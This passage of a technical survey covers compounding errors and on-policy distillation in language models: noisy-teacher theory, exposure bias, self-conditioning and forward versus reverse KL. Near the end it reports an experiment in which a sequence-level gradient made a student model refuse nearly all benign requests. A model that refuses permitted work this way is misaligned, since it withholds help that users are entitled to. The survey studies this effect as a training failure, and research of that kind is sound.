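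The paper's informal summary describes this dependence as optimal, but the formal lower bound on the number of demonstrations is somewhat weaker. It has an exponent of $H+1$ and an extra factor of $\eta\kappa$, which is 0.01 when $\kappa = 1$. For $\kappa = 1$ and 1,000 steps, the bound also applies only to target distances below $2^{-1000}$.

A simpler example from the same paper is more persuasive. Two deterministic policies differ only in their last action, and any earlier mistake leads to a dead end where they behave identically. The clean policies are as far apart as two distributions can be, but only one noisy demonstration in about 23,000 reaches the step where they differ.

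An interactive student avoids the dead ends. It generates its own text and queries the noisy teacher for a next token at each prefix, so a wrong token from the teacher does not enter later prefixes. For a deterministic $\pi^*$, Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose guarantee does not depend on $H$, even when the noise is unknown. The guarantee requires that $\eta$ is not too large and that the noise does not concentrate on one token. If the noise spreads over a large vocabulary, the factor is about 1.02 instead of 24,000.

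In general, with a stochastic $\pi^*$ and no limit on $\kappa$, their algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows with $H^2$. At $\eta = 0.01$ and $H = 1{,}000$, it has little advantage, since the bound for fixed demonstrations is only 2.3 times as large as the algorithm's, ignoring constants. At $\eta = 0.02$ and the same $H$, the bound for fixed demonstrations is about 29,000 times as large.

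The exponential factor also depends on mistakes that spoil every token after them. Suppose a teacher is supposed to explain vaccines without commas, but at each step it has a 1% chance of writing one, after which it continues as before. Almost none of its 1,000-token answers would be free of commas, but nearly every token in them would still be a good example. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would give a comma a 1% probability at each step, and greedy decoding would avoid commas as long as some other token was more probable.

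If any single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, the teacher succeeds in only about $(1-\eta)^H$ of its attempts, so the exponential factor is roughly the inverse of its success rate. A teacher that gets 60% of its answers right would have a factor of about 1.7. The factor reaches the thousands only for a teacher that almost always fails when it samples a whole answer, even though its next-token probabilities still favor the right tokens. Few developers would use such a teacher's complete answers as demonstrations.

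### Tests with noisy teachers

The experiments by Sriraman and colleagues use teachers of this kind. In the first, small transformers add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write each running total. The clean teacher is almost perfect. At each step, the noisy teacher has a 20% chance of drawing a random digit, and after its first wrong total, all its later output is random. Only about 0.3% of its demonstrations contain no errors.

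With the clean teacher, SFT learned fastest. With the noisy teacher, SFT learned nothing, and standard on-policy distillation also failed to learn, even after more than a million interactions. A variant called NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that NAIL generates the student's text greedily, while standard distillation samples it. When the student samples a mistake, it ends up on prefixes where this teacher's guidance is random. Interaction was therefore not enough, and the student also had to stay on prefixes where the teacher's guidance was good.

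The other experiment used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as student. At a sampling temperature of 1, the teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems. All the interactive methods clearly beat SFT in this setting, and the best of them raised the student's score from 9.1% to roughly 40%. At temperature 4, the teacher's text often degenerated into random characters, and it solved none of the problems. In that setting, only the versions of NAIL improved on the student's starting score.

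The result at temperature 1 is weak evidence about noise, because the student is smaller than the teacher and probably cannot represent it. Sriraman and colleagues call this setting likely misspecified. The handicap at temperature 4 is artificial, since a developer could remove it by lowering the temperature.

### Where the three accounts conflict

| | Can the student represent the teacher? | What counts as success | Fixed demonstrations | Teacher feedback on the student's text |
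| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | No, but some student comes close | Closeness to the teacher | Factor of order $H$ for token losses, constant for the $\rho$-estimator | Same factor for some methods, open for others |
| Zhang and colleagues (theory) | No, and every student may be far away | Reward on one task | May need very many, even at $H = 1$ | Helps if the teacher's scores suit the reward and the student |
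| Sriraman and colleagues | Yes, apart from the noise | Closeness to the error-free teacher | Exponential in $H$ in the worst case | Polynomial in $H$, or no growth for a deterministic teacher |

Neither of the two later papers shows that interaction avoids the order-$H$ barrier. Sriraman and colleagues assume that the student class contains the clean teacher, so the best model's distance from it is 0 and remains 0 when multiplied by $H$. Their exponential factor comes from something else. Zhang and colleagues measure reward on a particular task instead of closeness to the teacher.

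In the example with a coverage coefficient of 1,000, a student that always gives the right long answer is at a squared Hellinger distance of 1.94 from the teacher, and one that always gives a wrong answer is at 2. A method that comes within a constant factor of the smallest distance could return either, so the $\rho$-estimator can satisfy its guarantee and still return a student that earns no reward.

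Zhang and colleagues also found that real models can differ a lot in style but little in accuracy. They compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The total variation distance between the two models' distributions of answer length was 30%, but their accuracy on AIME differed by only 5.5 percentage points. A guarantee that covers every possible reward has to account for the difference in length, even though a developer who cares only about correct answers can ignore most of it.

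For closeness to the teacher, the theorem about the order-$H$ barrier covers some interactive methods, including one that trains a separate policy for each step in turn. Rohatgi and colleagues list the other interactive methods as an open problem. Their hardness result doesn't apply when the student sees the teacher's token probabilities, as it does in on-policy distillation.

The papers also seem to disagree about distillation between models of the same architecture, because they used different standards. Sriraman and colleagues tried to explain reports that on-policy distillation beats SFT even in this case, while Zhang and colleagues found no gain. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the student matched the teacher as it was, including its mistakes. The noisy-teacher theory also predicts that SFT will achieve this without an exponential number of demonstrations. The exponential factor appears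 only when the student must do as well as an error-free teacher.

Standard on-policy distillation also trains the student to match the teacher, mistakes included. It had no advantage over SFT in the addition task either, whether the teacher was clean or noisy. Only the greedy variant, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, did better than SFT with the noisy teacher.

One could settle the matter by repeating their experiment with a teacher whose greedy answers are much better than its sampled ones. If noise explains the reported gains, greedy on-policy distillation should then beat SFT on the teacher's sampled answers, even though both models have the same architecture. The comparison should also include SFT on the teacher's greedy answers, which might remove most of the noise without any interaction.

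## Whether errors build up in real generated text

In theory, errors can grow quickly with length or hardly at all, depending on the teacher, the student and the task. A popular argument predicts that they will ruin any text that is long enough. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake spoils the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The length at which it succeeds half the time is then

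$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, cite a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun for similar assumptions, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. Raising the accuracy of each step by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

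The argument assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before. Suppose half of a model's runs contain no errors and the other half have an accuracy of 0.98 per step. The average accuracy per step is still 0.99, but 62% of runs finish 69 steps without an error, rather than the 50% the formula predicts. The formula can also be too optimistic if accuracy falls as the text gets longer.

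It also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. This assumption holds for the comma rule, but not for a calculation in which the model can detect a wrong number and redo the sum.

### Scheduled sampling

Early research on text generators largely assumed that errors build up and tried to prevent it. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, mixed the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. Before each prediction, the training program feeds the model the true previous token with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise a token the model has just produced. Training starts at $\epsilon = 1$, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and $\epsilon$ then falls according to a schedule.

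In a test on photo captions, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A system trained this way won a major captioning competition in 2015. Training only on the model's own tokens from the start scored 11.2. Mixing in random words instead of the model's own scored 29.2, so some of the gain probably came from noise in the prefix rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes.

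*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that the method trains towards the wrong goal. As in Data as Demonstrator, the target is always the reference's next token, whatever the model has put before it. In the earlier two-letter example, "aa" has probability 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" have 0.3 each. If the model's own first letter replaces the true one, the prefix carries no information about the true second letter, so the best prediction is the overall frequency of each second letter, 0.7 for "a" and 0.3 for "b".

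As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the optimal model therefore treats the two letters as independent and, like separate classifiers, gives "ab" a probability of 0.12. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, a model with the right frequencies for the first letter would still do best by writing "b" after "a" 15% of the time. So scheduled sampling is inconsistent, because it would not learn the true distribution even with unlimited data. DAgger avoids this problem by asking the expert what to do after the learner's own prefix.

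Huszár suggested that scheduled sampling trains a model to rely less on its prefix. This may make mistakes less damaging, but it also discards information the model needs. He speculated that the good captions came from stopping training before it converged. He also proposed that maximum likelihood itself could explain poor samples. When a model can't match the data exactly, maximum likelihood makes it cover everything in the data, even if it then also produces some text that no person would write. Such a model could generate bad text even if its prefixes were perfect.

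### Recovery after a bad prefix

If a model writes worse because it is continuing its own text, it should write better after a human-written prefix. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this with a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, taken either from real articles or from the model's own output, and scored the next 20 tokens.

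On standard automatic measures, continuations of human prefixes were at most about 1% better than continuations of the model's own prefixes, and the difference did not grow with prefix length. For 20-token prefixes, human raters gave the continuations average quality scores of 3.74 after human prefixes and 3.72 after the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 5. For 60-token prefixes, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59.

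The model did depend on its prefix. He and colleagues found that BLEU scores were about 10% higher when the model continued an intact 60-token human prefix than when the prefix's words were shuffled. But the effect faded as the model continued writing, which they call self-recovery.

These tests used no prefix much longer than 100 tokens, and they mostly measured whether the text read like a Wikipedia article. A model can return to fluent prose after a false date without correcting the date. He et al. also point out that a model that ignored its prefix would pass, since its own mistakes couldn't affect it.

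### Measuring accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found more evidence of accumulation in longer texts. They compared the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, with a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the expert. The mismatch at each token was the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Their measure of accumulated error after $l$ tokens is

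$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{\text{total mismatch over } l \text{ tokens, on the model's own prefixes}}{\text{average mismatch per token, on reference prefixes}}.$$

If the model does equally well on both kinds of prefix, this equals $l$. In the worst case the classical bounds allow, it is $l^2$. Arora and colleagues gave the model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, let it continue up to a length of 512, and found near-quadratic growth.

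That description is right about the shape of the curve but could mislead about its height. Accumulation raised the total mismatch by 39% with ordinary sampling and by 61% with greedy decoding, according to the main results, though a caption in the same paper puts the greedy figure at over 70%. In the worst case, accumulation over 500 tokens would multiply the total mismatch by 500.

The excess also depended heavily on the decoding rule. It was 70% with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence by keeping several candidates at each step, but only 25% with sampling at a temperature of 1.2. The trained model was the same each time, so training on reference prefixes can't be the whole explanation. In one example, greedy decoding kept repeating a sentence about a naval blockade.

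Perplexity, the usual test score for language models, does not capture this effect. It is the exponential of the average log loss per token on held-out text, so the model always predicts the next token after a human-written (reference) prefix. Across text lengths, log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the average mismatch on reference prefixes, but at only 0.40 with the mismatch per token on the model's own text.

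The measure may be unreliable for two reasons. The stand-in expert was itself a small model trained by teacher forcing, and its probabilities may be inaccurate after the strange prefixes that greedy decoding produces. KL divergence can also grow with length even when regret does not.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Arora and colleagues found that the percentage of excess error grew almost linearly with length. If it reached 39% at 512 tokens, it would have been under 5% over the first 60. The study by He and colleagues could easily have found little excess error in texts of that length, especially with different measures of quality.

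### Mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues controlled how many mistakes a model's history contained, using a task in which every mistake is easy to identify. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is assigned 88 and "coach" −31, the correct answers are 88 and then 57. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

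They scored this in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. An old error therefore doesn't lower turn accuracy unless it makes a new error more likely.

The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but turn accuracy declined as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant $p$ was wrong.

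To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. The smaller models declined in this condition, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect.

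Accuracy at turn 100 then fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, including in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to continue text in the most probable way may continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

The Qwen3 models showed no such effect when they used their thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning could explain this result, since it trained these models to reason and rewards success instead of likely continuations. The handling of earlier turns could also explain it, because the software removed their reasoning from the history and the models' new reasoning did not refer to their earlier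 answers.

Other tests in the same paper make the second explanation plausible. Models without thinking mode did better when they could see only the most recent turns. Reasoning before an answer protected the Qwen3 models, but it isn't always enough, since asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that it is hard to identify wrong steps objectively in such tasks.

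### Longer tasks since 2025

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If one error makes the final sum wrong and all steps are equally hard, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These scores are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three.

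More recent evidence comes from tests of whole tasks. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, regularly updates its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which reports the task length at which a model's predicted success rate drops to a given level, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

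The time horizons are less certain than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

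If every error made the task fail, an increase in time horizon from 1 hour to 27, taken at face value, would require the error rate per hour of work to fall 27-fold. Models may instead have become better at repairing their mistakes, and time horizons don't distinguish between these explanations. The increase does show that $p^t$ sets no fixed limit on the length of tasks that models can complete.

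### Which part of a long task fails

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored different kinds of error separately. A model processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to update a count of the records so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The main tests used 20 runs of Qwen3-8B without thinking mode.

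The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, with no clear rise. Errors in recognising duplicates, however, rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, counting only the first such error in each run. The model missed duplicates of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in the ledger, but it did not get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

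A single error rate would have hidden these differences. Duplicate errors still rose when Serval stopped counting each run at its first error of any kind, so that the history was always correct. That analysis had only five late errors, but they suggest that self-conditioning was not the only cause.

In another test, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. This differs from self-conditioning, because a model can add 1 correctly at every later step and still be wrong by 10 each time. When Serval stated the correct count before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps. So an error in a value the model carries forward can last for the rest of a task, even if the model soon recovers its fluency after a garbled prefix.

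When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in copying and adding did not clearly increase. These results come from one artificial task and one family of small models, so the rates won't carry over to other settings.

### Separating the causes

A model can get worse late in a text because the context is long, because the context contains its own mistakes, or because its writing differs in some other way from the text it trained on. The experiments test different causes.

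| Experiment | Comparison | Cause tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | Human and model-written prefixes of equal length | Wrong prefix distribution | About 1% loss of quality, no growth up to 60 tokens |
| Arora and colleagues | Reference and model-written prefixes, up to 512 tokens | Wrong prefix distribution, combined with the decoding rule | 25–70% more mismatch, growing with length |
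| Sinha and colleagues, correct history | First turn and turn 100 | Long context | Decline in smaller models, almost none in the largest |
| Sinha and colleagues, planted errors | Different shares of wrong answers at turn 100 | Mistakes in context | Decline at every size without thinking mode, none in Qwen3 with it |
| Serval, duplicates | Early and late records | Long context, combined with the number of codes to remember | More missed duplicates and false alarms |
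| Serval, altered count | One wrong value in the history | Mistakes in context | The wrong value persisted in all 20 runs |

The planted errors are a cleaner test than natural ones, but they may not resemble the errors a model makes on its own, and the same may be true of the artificial errors that Wu and colleagues used for training.

The causes also need different remedies. Training a model on its own text directly addresses a wrong prefix distribution, and it can teach the model to recover from its mistakes if the samples contain them and the training signal favours recovery. It would do less for a model whose accuracy falls when the history is long but correct, unless the training texts were also long. A developer can distinguish these cases by replacing the history of a failing run with a correct one of the same length. If accuracy returns, mistakes in the history were the problem, and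 if it doesn't, the model's handling of long contexts needs to improve, whichever objective it was trained with.

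## Teacher feedback on the model's own text

On-policy distillation lies between imitation and reinforcement learning, since the student generates the text but learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token instead of a score for the finished response.

In the vaccine example, one update starts with the student sampling a 1,000-token answer. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the prompt and the student's answer, and computes at every position how probable it finds each possible next token. Suppose the student gave a comma a probability of 0.02 at token 300 and happened to write one, while the teacher gives it 0.001. The simplest version of the method scores the sampled token by the difference in log-probability,

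$$r_t = \log q(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t),$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $c_t$ is the prefix $(x, y_{<t})$. The comma's score is about −3.0, so the update makes it less likely at this point. A token that the teacher finds more probable than the student does gets a positive score and becomes more likely. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the student also learns about tokens it didn't sample.

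Like on-policy distillation, DAgger asks an expert about states the learner has reached, but it records one recommended action per state and retrains on the data from all rounds. On-policy distillation can use the teacher's full distribution, and it normally trains on text from the current student or a recent version of it, as Zhang (2026) explains in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*. DAgger's guarantee relies on pooling the data and on a convex loss, so it does not automatically apply to on-policy distillation.

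### Forward and reverse KL

The student's next move depends on how the developer measures the gap between the two models. The usual measures are both KL divergences, with the models in opposite roles:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Forward KL is an average over text sampled from the teacher, so it is large when the student assigns low probability to text that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the student's own samples and is large when the student often generates text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

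Suppose the teacher has two good ways to open an answer and uses each with probability 0.495. The remaining 0.01 is on a clumsy opening. A small student cannot reproduce this and has to settle for one of two distributions:

| Student | First good opening | Clumsy opening | Second good opening | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks one | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
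| Spreads out | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both good openings, even though it starts a third of its answers badly, while reverse KL is lower for the student that nearly always starts well but has lost the variety.

This contrast describes where training ends if the student cannot match the teacher. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, studied how training gets there. Each update changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. At a given prefix, and apart from the learning rate, the two divergences change the logit of token $v$ by

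$$\text{forward: } q(v)-\pi_\theta(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_\theta(v)\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q)\right].$$

The reverse update contains the student's probability for the token as a factor. If the student almost never generates a token, its probability barely changes, even when the teacher assigns it a high probability.

### New knowledge and inherited mistakes

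This factor matters when the student has something new to learn. Strauss and colleagues trained a student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to complete programs that call 96 Python library functions, all released after the student but known to the teacher. The student soon named the right function as often as the teacher did with forward KL, but learned much more slowly with reverse KL. On school math competition problems, some of which the students could already solve, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher. A likely reason is that forward KL pushes a small student to imitate reasoning it can't complete.

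The factor can even make a student temporarily worse when the teacher is better than the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* for an idealized update with three possible answers. Suppose an excellent answer earns 1 point, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0. The student gives them 1%, 79% and 20% of the time, and the teacher 50%, 10% and 40%, so the student averages 0.405 points and the teacher 0.55. A small reverse KL step takes probability from the mediocre answer, but about 89% of it goes to the bad answer because the student rarely gives the excellent one, so the student's expected reward falls. The corresponding forward KL step moves each probability in proportion to its distance from the teacher's, so the expected reward rises.

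Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, found forward KL gradients above ten million on tokens to which the teacher gave high probability and the student very low probability. Their formula is the derivative with respect to the student's probability, so it divides by that probability. In the gradient with respect to the logits, the division cancels, and the absolute values of the entries at one prefix add up to at most 2. Their remedy is a training target that favours tokens that are plausible under both models. It raised a small student's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.1% to 39.9%, though such a target should also slow the learning of anything new.

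Students learn their teachers' mistakes in the same way as their knowledge. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to leave the last item off an eight-item list in about a fifth of their outputs. Before training, students from four model families made this error at most once in 808 samples. After 42 training steps on the students' own text, forward KL raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points.

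To check that the factor was responsible, Li and colleagues scaled up the reverse-KL gradient to match the size of the forward-KL gradient, but only at the point where the list could end early. The students then picked up the error in every run on both model pairs tested. Reverse KL also does not reliably filter out the error. When training ran five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error at the teacher's rate. Qwen3 students that started out making the error in as few as 0.11% of samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. Greedy decoding did not reveal the error in these models because the most probable output was still a complete list. Developers therefore have to check sampled outputs for inherited errors.

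### The term that most implementations drop

With reverse KL, the divergence between complete responses equals the sum of the divergences at single tokens, averaged over the student's own text. The probability of a response is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum. Given a prefix, the average of one term of that sum is the divergence between the two next-token distributions, which we can call $D_t$:

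$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}{q(y_t\mid c_t)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t\right].$$

A similar identity made SFT a whole-sequence method, and it is tempting to conclude that token-level distillation is one too. But SFT uses fixed text. Here the student writes the text, so a change in its parameters changes both $D_t$ and the prefixes at which the teacher will be asked. By the product rule, the gradient has a term for each effect:

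$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_t\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta D_t\right]}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\sum_{s>t} D_s\right]}_{\text{future}}.$$

The second term comes from the probability of reaching a later prefix $c_s$, whose logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens before it. This term makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to later prefixes where the two models disagree.

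In a two-token example, the student and teacher both choose the first token, "a" or "b", with equal probability. Their second-token distributions are identical after "a" but have a divergence of 2 after "b". The local term has no effect on the first token, because the models already match there, but the future term pushes the student towards "a". If the student can never improve its second token, the whole-sequence divergence is lowest when it writes "a" 88% of the time, although the teacher does so only 50% of the time. If the student can learn the second token, the push towards "a" fades as it learns, and the best probability for "a" returns to 50%. The future term therefore changes the final result when the student cannot represent the teacher, but otherwise changes only the path training takes.

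Most implementations treat the student's text as fixed data during each update, which removes the future term. They train the student to match the teacher at each prefix, regardless of where the next token leads. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) states that the usual update is not the exact gradient of the sequence-level objective that motivates it. Zhang calls the fixed-prefix version a semi-gradient and names MiniLLM (2023) as an early exception, because it estimates the gradient of the whole-sequence divergence with policy-gradient methods. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the future term is also missing from SDPO and OPSD, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra feedback. Li and colleagues also credited each token only with its own score.

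### When looking ahead helps

Agrawal and colleagues argue for keeping the term. They constructed a two-step problem in which the models disagree on only one branch. The local gradient for the first step is zero, so training with it stays at the starting point, where the expected reward is 1/3, while training with the full gradient reaches 2/5. Their student cannot represent the teacher, which is the case where the two objectives can have different solutions.

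DistIL is a distributional version of DAgger. The teacher is a copy of the student that also receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error log or a correct solution. DistIL trains with forward cross-entropy, which has the same local gradient as forward KL, and adds a future term averaged over the remaining tokens. It was compared with SDPO, which uses reverse KL and only the local term, and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to one prompt by their final scores.

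| Best result | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, Qwen3-8B, 5 hours of training | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Science questions, Olmo3-7B, 5 hours of training | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Programs passing all tests, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |

The comparison with GRPO is fairer in science than in coding, because the only outside information in science was whether each answer was correct, and both distillation methods used the model's own correct answers as feedback. In coding, the distillation methods also used error messages, which GRPO ignores. DistIL's advantage over SDPO is harder to interpret, since DistIL changes both the divergence and the treatment of future tokens. The advantage could come entirely from better handling of tokens the student rarely writes, not from looking ahead.

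Strauss and colleagues changed only the gradient and got a much less favourable result. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B student on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. With the full sequence-level gradient, the student refused nearly all of them, while token-level training moved its refusal rate towards the teacher's. A Gemma pair showed the same over-refusal. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once a student has begun one, it differs little from the teacher on the remaining tokens. In a helpful answer, the student can differ from the teacher at hundreds of later tokens, and the future term penalises the answer's opening words for all of these differences.

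Strauss and colleagues call this a future agreement bias. They also proved that it can slow learning in a task where the student must find one path through a binary tree of depth $L$. The teacher takes the right path with high probability, but after a wrong first step it chooses at random, as the untrained student does. The full gradient therefore first pushes the student toward the wrong branch, and recovery takes a number of updates exponential in $L^2$. Token-level training needs about $L\ln L$ updates. The proof covers a student with a separate adjustable logit for every prefix, but a small transformer showed the same pattern.

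The bias helps if the path the models agree on also leads to good answers, and Strauss and colleagues give an arithmetic example. DistIL's averaging may avoid part of the harm, since a long answer no longer gets a larger penalty just for being long. Averaging would not remove the preference for formulaic text, on which the models agree more closely at each token. The refusal result is good evidence that a sequence-level objective can be worse for helpfulness than a token-level one with the same teacher and source of text.

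### Does it work by fixing compounding errors?

The usual explanation for the success of on-policy distillation, which comes from DAgger, is that the student learns what to do after its own mistakes, so errors stop compounding. A related explanation for the method's failures in agent tasks is that, after enough mistakes, the student reaches states where the teacher is unreliable too, and its scores are noise.

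Zhao and Yu (2026) tested the second explanation in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*. They had an untrained Qwen3.5-4B student attempt household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). Among the states from turn five onward, they picked those where the student disagreed most with a 9-billion-parameter teacher, and had the teacher take over from each state eight times.

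| Environment | Student finished | Teacher's takeovers finished | Lost runs rescued by at least one takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

Zhao and Yu conclude that the student had not drifted beyond what the teacher could handle. This is true of many states but overstates the overall result, since most takeovers failed. In about 86% of the lost WebShop runs, all eight attempts failed, though some of those runs may have had too few turns left for the teacher to succeed.

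Zhao and Yu's evidence about the scores is stronger. Students trained in the usual way often ran out of turns because they kept searching and checking. Another search or check is reasonable when judged by itself, and the teacher's token probabilities did little to discourage it. When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers, the probabilities it gave to the student's hedging and searching words fell two to three times as much as those it gave to the rest of the student's reasoning.

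They then fine-tuned the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing a takeover, and repeated ordinary distillation. The student's success rate rose from 65.8% to 81.9% on ALFWorld, from 34.6% to 55.9% on WebShop and from 34.6% to 47.8% on ScienceWorld, and it ran out of turns about half as often. Fine-tuning the teacher directly on the successful takeovers produced between half and two thirds of these gains, which means that much of the benefit came from a generally better teacher. The method uses no task reward, but another model judges which takeovers succeeded, so information about outcomes still enters the training.

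Restoring the future term would probably not have solved this problem. That term makes the updates to earlier tokens depend on later disagreement with the teacher, but it does not measure whether the task succeeds. If the teacher's scores do not penalize delay at any turn, a student that wastes all its turns may disagree with the teacher very little.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that successful distillation mostly makes good answers more frequent. Distillation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME math problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, but the original student caught up with 256 attempts per problem. After extra sampling and manual checks, the original student had solved 73 problems, and the students trained with two different teachers had solved 65 and 63 of those 73.

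This improvement could come from fixing compounding errors, because a model that often makes a mistake halfway through a solution it knows would improve in the same way. It could also come from training that only made good openings more common. The result also doesn't rule out teaching a student something new by training on its own text. Cui and colleagues used reverse KL, and the Python experiment shows that forward KL can teach a student function names it would almost never have written.

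### How agreement can hide a collapse

Cui and colleagues also reproduced a failure, with Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% for the teacher's own answers. Even before training, the teacher's scores were highest for the student's overlong, repetitive answers, almost none of which were correct. The average score $r_t$ at a prefix is minus the reverse KL there, so its maximum is zero, and it is close to zero when both models predict the next token equally well. Once a text has begun to loop, both models can easily predict the next repetition, so the score is close to its maximum.

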